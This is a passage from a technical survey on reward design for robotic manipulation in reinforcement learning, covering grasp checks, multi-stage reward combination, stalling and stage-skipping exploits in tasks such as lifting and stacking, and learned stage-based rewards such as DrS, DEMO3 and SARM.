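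A much tighter distance limit closes that gap. In *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020), a Fetch robot earned 50 × (h − 0.01) for raising a 5 cm cube to a height of h metres, but only while the centre of the gripper was within 1 cm of the centre of the cube. Closed fingers outside the cube can't get that close to its centre, so the cube has to be between them. A random policy will rarely satisfy this condition, so the reward remains sparse. For a PR2 robot, the paper instead required both grippers to touch the object.

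It is easy to leave part of a reward outside the gate by accident. The Sawyer task gives the largest of three values at each step:

- reaching: 0.1 × (1 − tanh(10d))
- grasping: 0.35 if both fingers touch the object
- lifting: the grasping reward plus 0.15 × (1 − tanh(15e)), where e is how far the object is below its goal height.

The lifting value includes the grasping reward but doesn't multiply the height term by it, so the robot can receive up to 0.15 for an object near the goal height even if no finger is touching it. This flaw is modest, since 0.15 is more than the 0.1 for perfect reaching but less than the 0.35 for touching the object with both fingers. The separate success bonus of 150 is a bigger problem because the task defines success as getting the object above the box, so an arm that knocked the object out would also receive the bonus.

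Gating also matters after the lift, when the robot is rewarded for carrying the object somewhere. Grigorov and colleagues rewarded transport only while the block passed the grasp check, was above a minimum height and was within 8 cm of the gripper. Placing the block is harder to gate because the robot has to let go. They therefore recorded whether the robot had carried the block at any point in the episode, and gave the bonus for an open gripper at the target only if it had.

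Another version of the reward in their code has no such record. It gives the bonus whenever the gripper is open and the block is within 7 cm of the target horizontally and 6 cm vertically. If the target is near table height, an arm could push the block there with open fingers and collect the bonus on every later step. The paper does not report this behaviour, but the record prevents it.

Success conditions also need to check that the object is held. The stated goal of DexSuite's *Lift* is to bring the cube to a set height with its horizontal position near a marker, and the description lists no grasp requirement. In the simulated cuboid-picking task, the lift bonus applies between 17 and 23 cm, and a successful lift ends the episode. If being in that height band is the only test, a cube that flies through it without being held counts as a success.

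One of two common additions that make this harder is a hold time, which requires the object to stay up for several steps in a row. A half-second hold rules out any toss that peaks less than about 31 cm above the line, and a one-second hold raises that to 1.2 metres. The policy should also observe how long the object has been up, or identical observations can lead to different rewards.

The other is a speed limit. ManiSkill counts its task as solved only when the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal and the arm's joints are nearly still, so swinging the cube through the goal doesn't count. Because the limit applies only to the arm's speed, it wouldn't exclude a cube that flies through the goal while the arm is still. A limit on the cube's own speed would exclude most of these cases, but a tossed cube could still pass at the top of its flight, where it is briefly almost still.

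### No slope towards closing the fingers

The main drawback of a grasp check is that it gives no guidance until it passes. A Panda gripper with its fingers 8 cm apart around a 5 cm cube has to close them by 3 cm before they touch it, and a contact check gives no reward for that movement.

The Isaac Lab lift task has the same gap, because no term rewards closing the fingers. The Franka arm usually learns to lift the cube anyway. In *RL Lift env can't train successfully*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reports that after they replaced the Franka with another robot, it would "only go close but not pick up". The user had also changed the cube's starting positions and removed a speed penalty, so the reward may not be the only cause. But this is the behaviour one would expect from a reward with this gap when a grasp is slightly harder to find.

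The usual remedy is a smooth bonus for closing the fingers, given only near the object. In Lee and colleagues' stacking reward, the bonus zone is small enough that a closed gripper pressed against the side of a 5 cm cube would not earn it.

Grigorov and colleagues used a wider zone in a separate cube-lifting task. Within 7 cm of the cube, their bonus increases as the fingers close, up to a maximum of 8. Farther away, the gripper gets a small bonus for staying open. The reaching term is 10 × e^(−d/0.1).

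The wide zone makes the bonus easy to find but also easy to collect without a grasp. The formula appears to add up the closure of the two fingers. If so, a gripper holding a 5 cm cube has a closure score of 0.75, because the cube stops the fingers, while an empty gripper can close completely and score 1.

| Gripper position | Reaching | Closing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripping the cube, centred | 10.0 | 6.0 | 16.0 |
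| Closed and empty, against the side of the cube | 7.8 | 8.0 | 15.8 |

Gripping the cube earns only 0.2 more than closing the gripper empty. Lifting the cube adds at least 15 more, so the best policy still involves a grasp, but the reward provides almost no incentive to grip the cube before the lift begins. Capping the closing bonus at the cube's width would fix this. With a cap of 0.75, the empty gripper would get 13.8.

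In Vezzani and colleagues' work, the closing reward has no distance condition. It averages a smooth closing score with a yes-or-no reading from a grasp sensor, then multiplies the result by a score for the height of the arm. Raising fully closed, empty fingers therefore earns half the maximum. That would be a serious flaw in a reward for lifting objects, but this reward trained a separate skill, "lift arm with closed fingers", which only had to produce useful movements for exploration. A higher-level policy learned to combine this skill with one for reaching the cube, and the final lifting policy earned reward only for the height of the cube.

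The distance term can also provide the slope. The Isaac Gym stacking reward averages three distances to the cube, one from the hand and one from each finger. Closing the fingers brings them closer to the cube's centre, so closing earns reward before contact. With the hand centred on a 5 cm cube, closing the gripper from 8 cm to 5 cm raises the term from about 0.74 to 0.83. An empty gripper beside the cube gains much less this way, because its hand and fingers are all farther from the centre.

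Zeng and Xu avoided the problem by having the gripper close automatically when it detected a contact force, instead of letting the policy control it. Closing the fingers was evidently not the only difficulty, because none of the policies trained on the sparse lifting reward succeeded within 50,000 steps. Those trained on a dense reward that a language model had written and repeatedly adjusted reached 100% success after about 19,000 steps.

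### Collecting the contact bonus

A contact bonus can cause a form of hovering in which the policy only touches or squeezes the object, because trying to move it risks losing contact.

Zeng and Xu observed this in a pushing task. Their robot had to push a pair of scissors to a target, and the first version of the reward weighted reaching the scissors much more than pushing them. Early pushes tended to lose contact, which lowered the reward, so the policy learned to touch the scissors and stay there. The language model ranked attempts by how close the scissors ended up to the target, and the system adjusted the reward to match that ranking. Over several rounds, the weight on pushing rose from 2.0 to 21.05.

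The same thing could happen with a grasp. In the Sawyer task, touching the object with both fingers earns 0.35 per step, and the most a policy can earn per step before the success bonus of 150 is 0.5. Raising the object therefore adds at most 0.15 per step. If a policy has never received the bonus, that gain provides little incentive to lift the object and risk dropping it.

One answer is to stop the closing bonus once the grasp check passes, as Grigorov and colleagues did in their pick-and-place reward. Squeezing the block indefinitely then earns nothing extra. The drawback is that the reward drops at the moment of the grasp. With the gripper centred on the block, the reaching and closing terms total about 2 just before the check passes and 1 just after. The arm can more than recover the loss afterwards by raising the block, which earns up to 2 points for the lift alone. But a policy could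 avoid the drop by stopping the fingers just short of a grasp.

Making the bonus small compared with the lift reward is simpler and leaves no dip. The bonus must still outweigh the distance reward that a clumsy attempt might lose, so no single value suits every task.

### When there are no contact data

Many real grippers have no force sensors in their fingers, but rewards for training in simulation can still use contact forces, which a simulator can report exactly. The reward is needed only during training, so it can use information that the finished policy never receives. Grigorov and colleagues trained with contact-based rewards and tested policies that used only colour and depth images, the arm's own joint readings and its previous action. The tests were also in simulation, and the success rate on pick-and-place was 86%.

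Training on a real robot is harder because the reward has to come from whatever the robot can measure. Finger position is the easiest substitute. A camera can estimate the object's height, though the fingers may hide the object during the grasp. Real trials also need limits that simulated trials can omit. In *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation*, an episode on the real arm ended if the gripper left the workspace or made more than 10 failed attempts to grasp the block.

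## Combining stages, and how policies skip or stall in them

A grasp check covers one stage of a task. Stacking one block on another takes at least five: reaching the block, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it over and letting go. The designer has to combine the rewards for these stages into a single number at every time step, and a poor combination can lead the policy to skip a stage or stall. A policy skips a stage when it collects a later stage's reward without performing the earlier stage the designer intended. It stalls when it stays in one stage because trying for the next would lower its return.

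### Sums, maxima and products

The simplest way to combine stages is to add their rewards, as in the robosuite Lift task. This works well when earlier stages stay complete as the robot moves on, but badly when the task ends with the robot undoing one of them. In lifting, the earlier stages do stay complete, since a gripper holding a cube in the air is still near the cube and still gripping it.

Suppose a designer turned Lift into a stacking task by adding a fourth term, worth 1 when the cube rests on another cube and the gripper has let go. While holding the cube in the air, the robot earns 1 for reaching, 0.25 for grasping and 1 for the raised cube, or 2.25 per step. After stacking it and backing the gripper 10 cm away, the robot earns 0.24 for reaching, nothing for grasping, 1 for the raised cube and 1 for the stack, or 2.24 per step, slightly less than for holding the cube.

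Taking the maximum over stages avoids this problem. The Stack task in robosuite does this, as does PickPlace, in which an arm sorts objects into bins. The table gives their rewards before scaling.

| Stage | Stack | PickPlace (one object) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 0 to 0.25 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Grasping | adds 0.25 to reaching | 0.35 |
| Lifting | 1 | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| Carrying to the target | adds up to 0.5 to lifting | 0.5 to 0.7 |
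| Finished | 2 | 1 |

In Stack, the reward is the largest of three values: reaching plus grasping, lifting plus aligning, and stacking. Once the block is stacked, the reward is 2 wherever the gripper goes. PickPlace returns the largest stage value until the object is in its bin. (The documentation calls the carrying stage "hovering", but it means holding the object near the bin.)

Taking the maximum of the stage rewards doesn't require the robot to go through the stages in order. PickPlace adds that requirement by giving the lifting reward only for a grasped object and the carrying reward only for a lifted one. The documentation lists no such condition for the final reward, so an arm that knocked a can into the right bin would apparently earn as much as one that placed it there, which may be acceptable for sorting objects.

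Taking the maximum also means that only the largest term affects the reward. While the arm holds an object in PickPlace, changes in the reaching term have no effect, because that term is at most 0.1 and the grasping term is 0.35. This is usually what the designer wants. But if the ranges of two stages overlap, the robot can make progress in the later stage without changing its reward.

Multiplying terms is stricter, since the product is zero if any factor is zero. The gated lift rewards described earlier are products of a height term and a grasp check. But each factor also weakens the guidance from the others. If four factors are all 0.5, their product is 0.06, and raising one of them to 0.6 adds only about 0.01, compared with 0.1 if that factor were the whole reward.

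A product also depends only on the present moment. It can require the robot to be gripping the block while lifting it, but not to have gripped the block before leaving it on the stack, because by then the gripper is empty.

### Remembering that a stage was passed

That requires the reward to keep a flag that switches on when the robot passes a stage and stays on until the episode ends. Grigorov and colleagues use such a flag to record whether the arm has carried the block. Nouri and colleagues' reward for new progress also relies on memory.

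Flags are useful when the robot has to give up something it was rewarded for, such as its grip on an object. If the grasp reward stays on after the first successful grasp, the robot can let go without losing that reward. But it can also grip the object for one step, drop it and keep collecting the reward. Giving a single bonus when the flag switches on prevents this repeated reward, although the robot still needs a reason to keep holding the object.

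Flags also create a problem for the learning algorithm, because the standard theory assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action. With a flag, the reward also depends on earlier events, which the policy may be unable to observe.

Suppose a block lies at the target under an open gripper, and the robot gets 10 points per step if it carried the block there but nothing if it pushed the block there. The two cases can produce identical observations. If they are equally common, an algorithm that estimates future reward from the observation will settle on about 5 points per step, which is wrong in both cases. The policy also has to choose the same action in both, even though the robot should move away after carrying the block and pick it up after pushing it.

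Including the flag in the observation as an extra 0 or 1 fixes this. Showing the policy a few recent observations usually isn't enough. Lee and colleagues gave their policies the last three readings from most of the robot's sensors because of delays in the arm's response. At 20 readings per second, these covered about a tenth of a second, so they could not show whether the arm had carried a block five seconds earlier.

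A task with several flags is easier to write as a reward machine, which is a small diagram of numbered states. Each event, such as a grasp, moves the task to another state and determines the reward. The policy needs the machine's current state as an input, for the same reason that it needs a flag as an input. Camacho, Varley and colleagues apply reward machines to robots that work from camera images in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*.

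### The Lego stacking study

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) provides the clearest test of how many stages a reward needs. A simulated Jaco arm with a three-fingered gripper had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Every episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy observed the joint angles and speeds, the position and orientation of both bricks, and their distances from the pinch point.

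They built their rewards from five components.

| Component | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | The pinch point is inside a box around the brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |
| Smooth reach | Grows as the pinch point nears the brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Smooth carry | While the arm holds the brick, grows as it nears the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |

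Each value replaces the previous one as the robot advances, so an arm that has lifted the brick gets 0.25, not 0.125 + 0.25.

For each of four reward variants, they trained ten policies from different random starting weights.

| Variant | Components | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | Stack | No learning |
| Grasp shaping | Grasp, stack | Learned to grasp, but very slowly |
| Reach and grasp shaping | Reach, grasp, stack | Learned to grasp much sooner, then stopped improving |
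| Full composite | All five | Learned to stack |

In separate experiments, policies trained with a sparse reward, given only for success, learned to lift a brick from the table and to stack a brick that started in the gripper. Training failed only when the arm had to do both in sequence.

The third variant shows that rewarding an early stage may not help with later ones. Holding the brick anywhere above 3 cm earned 0.25, with no extra reward for moving it towards the other brick. The smooth carry term adds that reward. The full composite also added the smooth reach term, so the experiment doesn't strictly separate their effects. But the arm could already reach and grasp without the reach term, so the carry term was probably the one that mattered.

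Popov and colleagues plotted returns instead of success rates and took a mean return above 100 as a sign of reliable stacking. An arm that held the brick at the stacking position for all 150 steps, earning 0.5 per step, would get only 75, so a policy can't pass 100 without stacking. Policies trained with the full composite reward passed 100 in under 10 million steps, equal to less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper sped this up. In a test from 1,000 random starts, a trained stacking policy succeeded 95.5% of the time, but they don't report which reward and starting positions it was trained with.

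They warn that "great care must be taken" with such rewards and list several failures. In one, the arm learned a grasp that was unsuitable for stacking. The grasp reward was the same for any grip that raised the brick, so an awkward grip caused no problem until the arm tried to place the brick. In another, the arm flipped the brick to collect the grasp reward. In a third, it held on to the brick and never stacked it.

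### Stalling at release

Popov and colleagues explain that in the third failure, the arm kept holding the brick because letting go would have ended the grasp reward before the stack reward began.

How bad this is depends on how often letting go succeeds. Let h be the reward per step for holding the brick at the stacking position, s the reward for a finished stack, and f the reward after a failed release. If the outcome is immediate and lasts for the rest of the episode, letting go with a probability p of success earns ps + (1 − p)f per step on average. This beats holding on when

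p > (h − f)/(s − f)

With their numbers, h is 0.5 and s is 1. If a failed release leaves the gripper next to the fallen brick, f is 0.125 and the threshold is 0.375/0.875, or about 43%. A policy that stacks the brick on one release in three would average 0.42 per step by letting go and 0.5 by holding on, so training would make attempts rarer, as with hovering.

This calculation makes several simplifications:

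- **The outcome is immediate.** If the stack takes 5 steps to register and the arm earns 0.125 in the meantime, the threshold rises to 48% with 50 steps left and 86% with 10 steps left. In the last 8 steps, even a certain success isn't worth it.
- **There is no second attempt.** If the arm can pick up the brick and return to the stacking position within 40 steps, the threshold falls to about 23% with 100 steps left.
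- **The fallen brick stays within reach.** If it rolls away and the reward drops to zero, the threshold is 50%.
- **The arm is already at the stacking position.** Farther away, holding the brick earns less than 0.5, but letting go is also less likely to succeed.

Lowering the brick may cause a similar loss before the fingers open. The grasp component only tests whether the brick is more than 3 cm above the table. A Duplo brick is about 1.9 cm tall, so the centre of a brick stacked on another is at about 2.9 cm. If the test used the brick's centre, the arm would lose the grasp reward while pressing the brick into place.

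The same formula gives higher thresholds for some later rewards. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, where the task is to stack one 4 cm cube on another, the reward is up to 2 for reaching, 4 to 5 while the arm holds the cube, 6 to 7 when the cube is on top of the other one, and 8 for success. Each stage's reward replaces those of earlier stages. The table assumes a single attempt and a gripper that ends up right beside the dropped object.

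| Situation before release | Holding | Success | Failure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lego brick at the stacking position (Popov and colleagues) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 43% |
| Cube held just above its place (ManiSkill) | 5 | 8 | 2 | 50% |
| Object held over its bin (robosuite PickPlace) | 0.7 | 1 | 0.1 | 67% |
| Block held above the other block (robosuite Stack) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 71% |

A high threshold matters less when letting go is easy. Dropping a can into a wide bin nearly always works, so its success rate exceeds the 67% threshold. Balancing a block is harder, especially for a policy still learning.

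Designers can reduce the loss at release in several ways. If a remembered flag kept the Lego grasp reward at 0.25 after a drop, the threshold would fall from 43% to 33%. In robosuite's handover task, one arm passes a hammer to another, and the reward includes a stage in which both arms hold it. The reward is at most 1.25 while the first arm holds out the hammer, 1.5 when both arms grip it, and 2 when only the second arm does. The first arm can let go without lowering the reward as long as the second has a firm grip.

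Another option is to make the reward independent of the grasp. The documentation of Rofunc, a robot-learning library, includes a copy of NVIDIA's Isaac Gym stacking task. The task's lifting and alignment rewards depend only on the cube's position. A 5 cm cube resting on a 7 cm cube is still high enough to count as lifted, so both rewards continue after the fingers open. The distance term is the larger of the gripper's closeness to the cube and the cube's alignment with its target, so backing the gripper away doesn't lower it either. The stacking reward takes over when the gripper is more than 4 cm from the cube. The drawback is that these rewards are the same whether or not the robot ever held the cube.

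ManiSkill adds a reward for opening the fingers once the cube is in place. This term is 0.5 while an 8 cm gripper holds the 4 cm cube, and it rises to 1 when the grasp check fails. The total reward per step is 6.75 while the gripper holds the cube motionless in place, 6.5 to 7 while the released cube is still settling, and 8 once it has settled. Releasing a properly supported cube therefore barely lowers the reward.

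But the test for being in place is loose, accepting a cube whose centre is up to 3.3 cm to the side of the other's. A 4 cm cube that is more than 2 cm off along one edge will topple when the gripper lets go. The reward for moving closer to the centre also disappears once the test passes. A policy could therefore hold the cube half over the edge and collect 6.75 per step, because letting go would always fail and moving towards the centre would earn nothing extra. This is a possibility in the code, not a reported behaviour. Keeping the placement term in the last stage would remove it.

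### How much more a later stage must pay

All of these cases depend on how much reward the robot receives per step in each stage. Suppose it receives r per step in one stage and r′ in the next, and can move between them without risk or delay. With n steps left, staying yields nr and advancing yields nr′, so advancing is better only if r′ is greater than r. Each stage must therefore give more reward per step than the one before it. If the reward is a sum of terms, the comparison must use the total at each stage, including any terms the robot loses by advancing.

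When advancing can fail, a small increase isn't enough. Rearranging the release formula gives

r′ > r + ((1 − p)/p)(r − f)

where p is again the chance of success and f the reward after a failure. The second part of the sum is compensation for the risk. In the Lego task, a policy that succeeds at one release in five would need r′ to exceed 0.5 + 4 × 0.375 = 2 per step before letting go was worthwhile. A finished stack earned half of that.

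The designer could make the last stage worth much more, which lowers the threshold for attempting it. This doesn't help a policy whose training data contains no successes, because the larger reward never appears in that data. Very large jumps between rewards can also make estimates of future reward harder to learn. Lowering the reward for holding the object has a similar effect on the threshold, but weakens the guidance towards the stacking position.

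Ending the episode at success, as in SAPIEN's lifting task, can undo a correct ordering of stage rewards because the robot collects r′ only once. In the Lego task, with 100 steps left and a discount of 0.99, holding the brick at the stacking position earns a discounted total of 0.5 × 63.4, or about 32. Staying beside a brick on the table earns about 8. Stacking would earn only 1 if it ended the episode, even though 1 is the largest reward per step. Popov and colleagues avoided this by giving every episode a fixed length.

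The Isaac Gym task in Rofunc ends the episode when the cube is stacked. A gripper that holds the cube exactly in place earns the full distance, lifting and alignment rewards at every step. Stacking is the better choice only if its single reward exceeds the sum of those three multiplied by the discounted number of steps left. With a discount factor of 0.99, that multiplier is 63 with 100 steps left and approaches 100 in very long episodes. The reward weights are in a separate configuration file, so someone who raises the alignment weight or lengthens the episode could make stalling the best policy without changing the reward code.

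Ending an episode can also serve as a penalty. Lee and colleagues stopped a trial when the wrist sensor measured more than 2 newtons sideways or 2.5 newtons vertically, and counted all later reward as zero. Because their rewards are never negative, an arm that presses too hard on the stack loses any reward it could still have received.

### A five-stage reward for stacking odd shapes

In that work on stacking objects of diverse shapes, a Sawyer arm had 20 seconds to put a red object on a blue one, with a green object in the way. The shaped reward was used only to train policies in simulation. It has five stages, each with its own score between 0 and 1.

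| Stage | What raises the score | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach and grasp | Moving to the red object, then closing the fingers | 0 to 0.2 |
| Lift | Raising the object from 5.5 to 10 cm, multiplied by the closing score | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Hover | Bringing it to a point 4 cm above the blue object | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Stack | Having it in the right place, yes or no | 0.8 |
| Leave | Moving the gripper to 10 cm above the stacked object | 0.8 to 1 |

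At each step, the software finds the latest stage with a score above 0.1. The total reward is the sum of that stage's score and the number of stages before it, divided by five. Each stage therefore has its own range of rewards, and a later stage always gives at least as much reward as an earlier one. The designer can change the formula inside a stage without changing this order.

The lift and leave stages look like fixes for particular failures. In the lift stage, the closing score is only a partial check for a grasp, because a policy earns half of it for closing the fingers even when the grasp sensor detects nothing. A policy could therefore earn half the lift score by balancing the object on closed fingers.

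The leave stage deals with stalling. The stack stage gives 0.8 even while the gripper is still holding the object, so opening the fingers doesn't reduce the reward if the object stays put. The robot can earn the remaining 0.2 only by moving away, so it has to let go. By the formula above, letting go from this position is worthwhile only if it succeeds at least about 78% of the time. That is the second-highest threshold worked out here, but the object must already be within 1 cm of its resting height and 3 cm of the centre, so success is much more likely than with a brick held in mid-air.

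The reward is still flat between the two stages. The leave score passes 0.1 only when the gripper is about 5.8 cm above the object, so the policy gets no extra reward for the first 5.8 cm of the retreat. At the arm's top speed of 7 cm per second, that takes at least 17 steps. In DeepMind's *rgb stacking* (2021), a public re-implementation of the task, the threshold is 0.01, which shortens the flat stretch to about 3.1 cm.

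### Skipping the grasp, step by step

A single missing condition in the hover stage can let a policy skip two stages. In Lee and colleagues' printed formula, the hover score depends only on the distance between the red object and the point 4 cm above the blue one, so the robot doesn't have to grip or raise the red object to score. The score exceeds 0.1 when that distance falls below 16.7 cm, and the basket is only 25 cm wide.

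Suppose both objects are 4 cm cubes on the basket floor, 20 cm apart, and the arm pushes the red cube towards the blue one with closed fingers.

| Position of the red cube | Active stage | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm from the blue cube, fingers against its side | Reach and grasp | 0.14 |
| Pushed to 15 cm | Hover | 0.43 |
| Pushed to 10 cm | Hover | 0.46 |
| Pushed against the blue cube | Hover | 0.54 |

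The designers intended the arm to grip and lift the cube, which would earn it 0.2 for gripping the cube at its starting place and 0.4 for lifting it 10 cm there. Pushing the cube along the floor earns more than either.

The policy also loses the guidance it would need to recover. Once the hover stage is active, the total reward already includes full credit for grasping and lifting, so moving the gripper to the cube and closing the fingers adds nothing. Raising the cube would still increase the hover reward, but the policy would have to discover the grasp without intermediate rewards. The stages are in the right order and each gives more reward than the last, but the design fails because the robot can enter the third stage without completing the first two.

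With this formula, an arm that did nothing would also earn more than 0.4 per step whenever the cubes started within about 16 cm of each other. The training code probably had another condition, since the paper's example of a successful episode starts in the reaching stage and goes through lifting before hovering.

In *rgb stacking*, the hover score is zero unless the centre of the red object is about 5 cm above the basket floor. A 4 cm cube on the floor has its centre at 2 cm, so pushing it along the floor does not earn the hover reward.

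As a side effect of the height condition, the stage that checks whether the fingers are closed hardly matters in this version. The lift score starts only at 5.5 cm, and with the threshold lowered to 0.01, the hover stage is active anywhere within about 27 cm of its target. The objects start inside a 20 cm square, so the hover stage nearly always takes over before the lift score begins.

A policy could exploit that with a tall object. One of the red objects is 15 cm long, so when it stands on end its centre is 7.5 cm above the floor, high enough to pass the height check. If it stood next to a blue object 4 cm tall, with their centres 4 cm apart horizontally, the policy would earn about 0.56 per step without a grasp. Requiring the grasp sensor to detect the object during the hover stage would prevent this. The policy would lose no reward at release, because the stack stage applies once the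 object is in place.

DeepMind's policy for this object apparently didn't get stuck there, since it stacked the object in 83.5% of test episodes. The five released policies, each trained on a different set of objects, averaged 75.6%. The lowest success rate, 47.4%, was for a set in which the robot may first have to use the red object to turn over the blue one, and the reward has no separate stage for that step.

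## Learning the dense reward from stage labels

In most of the rewards described so far, each stage check takes only a line or two of simulator code, such as a test of whether both fingers touch an object or whether the object is within 2.5 cm of its target. The smooth terms between those checks take more work to write, and they cause much of the hovering and stalling. In several methods, the designer therefore writes only the stage indicators, which are yes-or-no tests for whether the robot has reached a phase of the task. A model then learns the reward within each stage from the robot's own attempts or from recordings.

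### One classifier per stage

*DrS* (Mu, Liu and Su, 2024) applies this idea to simulated robot arms. Its pick-and-place task has three indicators: the gripper holds the object, the object is within 2.5 cm of the goal, and the robot and object are nearly still. Training repeats four steps.

1. The policy attempts the task, and the software records the highest stage that each attempt reached.
2. For each stage k, a small neural network called a classifier learns to separate attempts that got beyond stage k from attempts that didn't.
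3. The software computes the reward for each state from the stage number and that stage's classifier.
4. The policy trains on this reward and makes new attempts.

The formula in the third step is

R = k + α tanh(C(s′))

where s′ is the state after the action, C is the output of the classifier for stage k, and α is 1/3. Since tanh stays between −1 and 1, the classifier can raise or lower the reward by at most a third.

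| Stage | Condition | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Object not yet held | −0.33 to 0.33 |
| 1 | Gripper holds the object | 0.67 to 1.33 |
| 2 | Object at the goal | 1.67 to 2.33 |
| 3 | Robot and object also still | 3 |

Every reward in a stage is at least 0.33 higher than any reward in the stage before. Any α below 1/2 would keep the stages' reward ranges from overlapping. Lee and colleagues' stacking reward uses hand-written formulas to produce a similar ordering. When Mu and colleagues instead added up the outputs of all the classifiers, the resulting reward was much worse for training new policies.

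Within a stage, the reward depends on which states tend to lead to the next stage, not on distance. Suppose the classifier is trained on equal numbers of states from both groups and outputs log-odds, as such classifiers normally do. A gripper position that is three times as common in attempts that led to a grasp as in those that didn't would get an output of ln 3, or about 1.1, and a reward of 0.27. A position equally common in both groups would get 0. The classifier can learn to score a good angle of approach more highly, which a plain distance term cannot do.

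The classifier also offers some protection against hovering, but only while it keeps training. If the policy hovers around the object without grasping it, those attempts go into the failed group, and the reward for hovering falls as the classifier trains on them.

Older imitation methods train a classifier to tell the policy's attempts from demonstrations. As the policy improves, the two become hard to tell apart, and the classifier ends up little better than chance, so its output is useless for training another policy. DrS trains its classifier to tell successes from failures, which remain different however good the policy gets, so designers can reuse the learned reward after training ends.

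### Results on new objects

To test this, Mu and colleagues learned rewards on one set of objects, froze them, and used them to train policies from scratch on different objects.

| Task | Objects for learning the reward | New objects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-place | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turning a faucet | 10 | 50 |
| Opening a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

On all three tasks, the learned reward worked better than a reward equal to the stage number. On pick-and-place and faucets, it did about as well as the benchmark's hand-written reward. Mu and colleagues don't claim the same for cabinet doors, where the hand-written reward took the most effort to write.

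That reward has over 100 lines of code, 10 candidate terms and more than 20 adjustable numbers, and it took the benchmark's developers over a month. DrS needed seven lines of code for two true-or-false functions, one testing for a grip on the handle and the other testing if the door has opened far enough. The task's own success test serves as the third indicator.

This comparison leaves out the work of producing demonstrations. DrS can run without them, but the experiments used 100 to 200 per task, all generated by a policy that had already been trained, presumably with another reward.

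On pick-and-place, merging three stages into two slowed learning, and with a single stage the learned reward failed to train policies on new objects. Counting the object as placed when it was within 5 or 10 cm of the goal, instead of 2.5 cm, had little effect on how fast policies learned. This looser threshold applied only to an intermediate stage, and the success condition stayed the same.

### Adding demonstrations and a world model

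DrS mostly used exact readings from the simulator as input. *Multi-Stage Manipulation with Demonstration-Augmented Reward, Policy, and World Model Learning* (López Escoriza, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to camera images in a method called DEMO3. The robot first learns to copy a few demonstrations. It then practises while learning a world model, a network that predicts the results of actions, and uses the model to plan. At first, half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations.

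DEMO3 uses almost the same reward formula as DrS, but its labels are more precise. DrS gives every state in an attempt the same label, so if the robot grasps an object, drops it and never picks it up again, the states after the drop still count as examples of what leads to a grasp. DEMO3 labels each state by the highest stage reached from then on, so it counts those states as failures.

López Escoriza and colleagues tested DEMO3 on 16 simulated tasks with 5 to 100 demonstrations each. The table compares its average success rate with that of the best alternative. MoDem also combines demonstrations with a world model but doesn't learn a dense reward. LaNE rewards the robot for staying close to the demonstrations, as measured by a pretrained image network.

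| Tasks | DEMO3 | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| ManiSkill, robot arm | 76.4% | 33.8% (MoDem) |
| ManiSkill, humanoid | 92.0% | 41.7% (MoDem) |
| Meta-World | 78.0% | 71.4% (MoDem) |
| robosuite | 87.5% | 90.5% (LaNE) |

The reported improvement in data efficiency is 40% on average and 70% on the hardest tasks. The learned reward accounts for only part of this. On the ManiSkill arm tasks, a version without it still gained a lot from copying the demonstrations and training on them repeatedly. The learned reward helped most on long tasks such as inserting a peg, especially with few demonstrations.

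On cube stacking and peg insertion, DEMO3 learned almost as fast with two stages as with a hand-written dense reward. A few demonstrations and two stage indicators could therefore replace most of the reward design for these tasks.

### Recognising stages from video

A real robot has no simulator to report the current stage. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SARM*, trained a model to estimate it from video, mainly for folding T-shirts. SARM is one of the best-documented models of this kind. People watched recordings of demonstrations and marked where each stage began and ended. The simpler of two labelling schemes had five stages:

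| Stage | Share of an average demonstration | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt | 5% | 0 to 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.10 to 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.35 to 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 0.90 to 1 |

Within a stage, the label rises steadily with time, so a robot halfway through folding gets 0.625. Labelling by elapsed time alone would be much less consistent, because a fully flattened shirt could score anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on how long the flattening took.

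SARM first estimates the stage and then the progress within it. Some of its training clips end with earlier frames in reverse order, which teaches the model that progress can fall. Chen and colleagues compared SARM with ReWiND, which estimates progress without stages, and VLC, a vision-language model trained to rank later frames higher. They tested the models on 36 attempts by a real robot, split equally between successes, partial successes and failures. The table shows how many of each the models classified correctly.

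| Model | Successes | Partial successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARM | 12 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| SARM without reversed frames | 12 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| ReWiND | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| VLC | 12 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A model can therefore recognise every success and still be a poor reward, because it also scores failures highly. SARM's result may overstate how well it would do in reinforcement learning, since the policies in this test had learned by imitation and training hadn't pushed them towards states that the model would overrate.

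Chen and colleagues mainly used SARM to decide which parts of 200 hours of demonstrations a policy should copy. Training gave more weight to parts that made more progress and none to parts that lost progress. The policy folded a flat shirt in 10 of 12 trials and a crumpled one in 8 of 12. Copying everything equally led to 1 success with the flat shirt and 0 with the crumpled one, while using ReWiND's scores led to 6 and 3.

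In *SARM2*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several tasks and used it for reinforcement learning on real robots. The model recognises 21 general actions, such as picking, placing and folding, so a new task needs no stage list of its own. For each task, they started from one policy and improved it over three rounds with different rewards.

| Reward | Folding flat shorts | Folding crumpled shorts | Cleaning a whiteboard |
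|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
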